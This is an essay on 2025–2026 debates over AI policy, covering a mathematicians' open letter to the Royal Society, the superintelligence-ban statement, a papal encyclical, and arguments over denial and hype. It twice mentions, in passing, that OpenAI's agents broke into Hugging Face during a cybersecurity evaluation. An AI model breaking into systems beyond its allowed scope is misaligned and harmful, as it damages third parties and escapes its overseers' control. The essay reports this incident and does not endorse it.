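On 16 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the society, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and asked the society to declare an emergency. By the next day almost 200 researchers had signed the letter, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

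The signatories began with mathematics, writing that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. According to *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI* (Kovalenko, 2026), they also thought AI might soon surpass people in mathematics and could advance just as quickly in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They therefore saw no grounds to dismiss warnings about those dangers as exaggeration, and asked the society to use its authority to convey this to the government and the media.

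The signatories could judge the first part well because they could check the mathematics themselves. The inference from mathematics to weapons is less certain. A developer can train a model on proofs using a program that checks each attempt immediately. The same approach works for computer attacks, because a program can test whether an attack worked, but a biologist has to wait for a culture to grow.

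People can also read too much into a single skill, as Hofstadter did with chess, though the models that now prove theorems can also write software. More direct evidence about cyberattacks came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

The signatories expected people to suspect them of repeating company publicity. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them had "any significant involvement with AI companies". Green (2026) explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often ask whether talk of danger is just hype, and that mathematicians could see the speed of progress independently. The post appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, who supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with AI companies.

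This rule dealt with one motive but not with the wounded pride the signatories might have felt after watching machines overtake their profession. Wounded pride would more naturally have led them to play the machines down, though, and they did the opposite. They also wanted the society to warn the country, not to protect mathematicians' jobs. The Fields medallists' statement five days earlier was mostly about the health of mathematics.

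The letter is the clearest case so far of experts calling for action on behalf of society because machines outperformed them, though the signatories were also responding to warnings from AI companies' leaders. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, mentions AI executives who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%.

According to Kovalenko, the signatories proposed neither a plan for regulation nor a moratorium. Leaving these out probably made it easier for them to agree, and mathematicians have no special knowledge of how to write a law. But it also let the society take the letter seriously without committing itself to anything.

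On 29 October about 300 people filled the society's London headquarters for a conference called "Mathematics in the age of AI", and another 700 joined online. The conveners, Green and Jon Keating, wanted a "constructive" way forward, and the programme included technical talks on number theory. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind. Six weeks after they wrote about a danger to civilisation, much of the discussion was about mathematics again.

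### The statement against superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

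The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Fortune (2025) described including Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI.

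The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, as did the musician will.i.am, the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives some of their reasons. Fry feared a power that people "could neither understand nor control". Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising, none of which requires superintelligence.

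The ban would not help the signatories from the arts in their trade. Image generators and chatbots could still imitate illustrators and novelists, since neither outperforms everyone at everything. It is therefore hard to explain the artists' support as an attempt to protect their incomes, although some may have signed because they were already angry with the companies.

The ban would turn outperformance into a legal threshold. A regulator can't compare a system with all humans until someone has built it, and by then the company has broken the law. The regulator would need earlier warning signs, such as the amount of computing power in a training run or the results of tests on smaller models, but the signatories didn't choose any. They also didn't say who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public was willing.

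Under the condition about public support, the ban would remain if most people didn't want a superintelligent system, even if engineers had proved it perfectly safe. This would hold even if people's only reason was that they would feel humbled. The signatories would thus let symbolic threats count in law as well as realistic ones. A democracy can reasonably do this, as countries already protect landscapes and old buildings for reasons other than safety or money.

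The statement calls for a "prohibition", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to a race. In the same poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe.

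### The Pope's argument from human dignity

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter of teaching to the whole Catholic Church, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the rights of industrial workers.

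In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, whatever their abilities. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, applies this to AI and states that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or cognitive achievements. Someone who believes this doesn't need to find a task that machines will never manage, because human dignity would be undiminished even if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis or wrote better sermons than a priest.

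The Church taught this long before anyone built a computer, so it isn't a redefinition. People who don't believe in God can accept something similar. Most of them already think a newborn has the same right to life as a professor, though the professor outperforms the newborn at almost everything.

The argument also supports both kinds of policy demand. Leo XIII used it in 1891 to defend fair wages and workers' associations. In October 2026, Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He thought many of the ethical principles were already known and the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

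Human oversight can lead to worse decisions, however. If a machine chose treatments better than doctors did, a doctor who overruled it would sometimes harm a patient. A defender of the Pope's view might reply that someone must answer for the decision, and that the patient is owed an explanation from a person. That is a good reason to keep the doctor responsible, but a health service would still have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in return.

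### Denial and hype

Many arguments about AI policy begin with a disagreement over what AI can do. One side thinks that people who belittle AI are delaying preparations for it. The Royal Society signatories warned that it would be too late to respond if the public recognised the danger only once its effects were obvious.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives an unusually frank first-person account of belittling AI. Timothy Gowers, a British Fields medallist, didn't sign the medallists' statement about mathematics, but he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman. He wrote that part of him had resisted thinking about extinction because he might then have to do something about it. He wondered how he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years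 and didn't make a big effort to reduce the risk.

Turing blamed such resistance on intellectual pride, but Gowers was avoiding a duty. People with no status to lose might also avoid the subject to escape a duty.

Gowers compares the stock dismissals of extinction risk from AI, including his own, to those of climate deniers, who repeat arguments that scientists answered long ago. In January 2025 he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The usual reply is that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling any desire, much as a chess program takes your queen without wanting to win. Gowers doesn't expect such replies to end the argument, and he remains very uncertain about the risk. He only asks people who dismiss it to learn the replies and answer them.

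On the other side, critics say claims about AI's abilities serve AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender, who calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They think predictions of doom advertise AI as effectively as promises of miracles, because both make it sound immensely powerful. In their view, governments should deal with what companies are doing now, such as taking people's data, replacing workers with inferior systems and automating decisions about welfare or policing.

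Mathematicians have voiced part of this worry too. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes the warning in June's Leiden Declaration that developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. The warning was sensible, but the incentive didn't make the later results false, and mathematicians could check those results themselves.

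Neither side's account of what drives policy fits the evidence very well. If denial were the main obstacle to preparation, we would expect the governments that accepted AI's power to be the first to prepare for its dangers. But South Korea and China fully accepted AlphaGo's victories and responded mainly by investing in AI. Conversely, most Americans already wanted AI to be managed carefully years before ChatGPT.

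Some critics also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in their experiments with the public, but legislators have limited time and could still neglect one problem while debating the other. Some events are relevant to both debates, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a present harm that happened because the agents were so capable.

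Companies can profit from warnings about AI as well as from boasts. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House advises readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with China. Even if a warning is true, a law based on it can benefit the company that gave it, for example if only the largest firms can afford to comply.

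### Four combinations of belief and policy

People can support or oppose strict rules on AI, meaning binding limits on what companies may build or sell, whether or not they think AI is very capable. Yet both sides of the policy argument tend to assume that people who think it is very capable will want strict rules and that people who doubt it won't.

| | Wants strict rules | Opposes strict limits |
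|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to become extremely capable | Yoshua Bengio | Marc Andreessen |
| Expects much less | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Bengio, who signed the superintelligence statement, said that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. Before anyone builds superintelligence, he wants scientists to work out how to design systems that can't harm people.

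Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests heavily in technology, has equally high hopes for AI. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He wanted companies to be free to build AI as fast as they could. He dismissed the danger of extinction, arguing that machines aren't alive and don't want anything, and Gowers made much the same argument in 2025. Andreessen and Bengio therefore disagree more about whether people can control AI than about how clever it will be.

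Bender and Hanna want strong rules partly because they think the systems are bad. If a city uses a poor program to decide who gets housing, the city will turn away families who qualify, and officials may trust the program because of its makers' high praise. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against a low opinion of AI's mathematical ability, but they don't make the housing program any fairer. Bender and Hanna could therefore be wrong about AI in mathematics and still be right about the housing program.

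Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold the fourth view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise to use it. They distinguish what a model can do in a test from how much power it gives people outside the test, and they expect people to remain in control. They are sceptical of safeguards inside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so they would rather improve the defences of email services.

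They fit the table less neatly than the others. They could accept every AI proof and still expect hospitals and offices to change slowly. They support milder rules, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies, which they think would concentrate power and make society less resilient. Their argument about slow adoption is least reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to reorganise.

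The table shows that these combinations are possible, but not how common they are. Surveys that link perceived risk to support for regulation don't measure this either, because someone can rate AI's capability high and its risk low, or the reverse, as Andreessen and Bender show.

Disputes about what AI can do matter more for some rules than for others. An illustrator's right to refuse to have her pictures copied doesn't depend on how well the machine draws, but a limit on models that could help someone make a biological weapon makes sense only if some model can do that or soon will. People who belittle AI can therefore seriously weaken the case for such a limit, and people who exaggerate it can persuade a government to spend years on a danger that doesn't exist.

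Calling an opponent's view denial or hype doesn't help a government decide which of these is happening, because both words describe why someone holds a view. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the Fields medallists' objections to AI "will not age well". Nobody can check that prediction yet. He also pointed out that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof several times, from geometric constructions to proofs that rely on computers, which historians can check regardless of who employs him.

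Suppose a company announces that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous toxin. A critic calls this hype, and the company's supporters call the critic a denier. Outside testers could ask two groups of volunteers to plan how to make a harmless substance that is about as difficult to produce, with one group using the model and the other using only a search engine. Chemists would then mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the two groups did equally well, the critic would be right about this model, but if the group with the model did much better, the government would have a reason to restrict it.

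Bengio and Bender could both support a law that required such tests, since he expects them to reveal dangerous abilities and she expects them to expose false advertising. They might still disagree about what to do with the results. They would also have to agree on who chooses and pays the testers, because a company that controls the test can make its model look more powerful or more harmless than it is.
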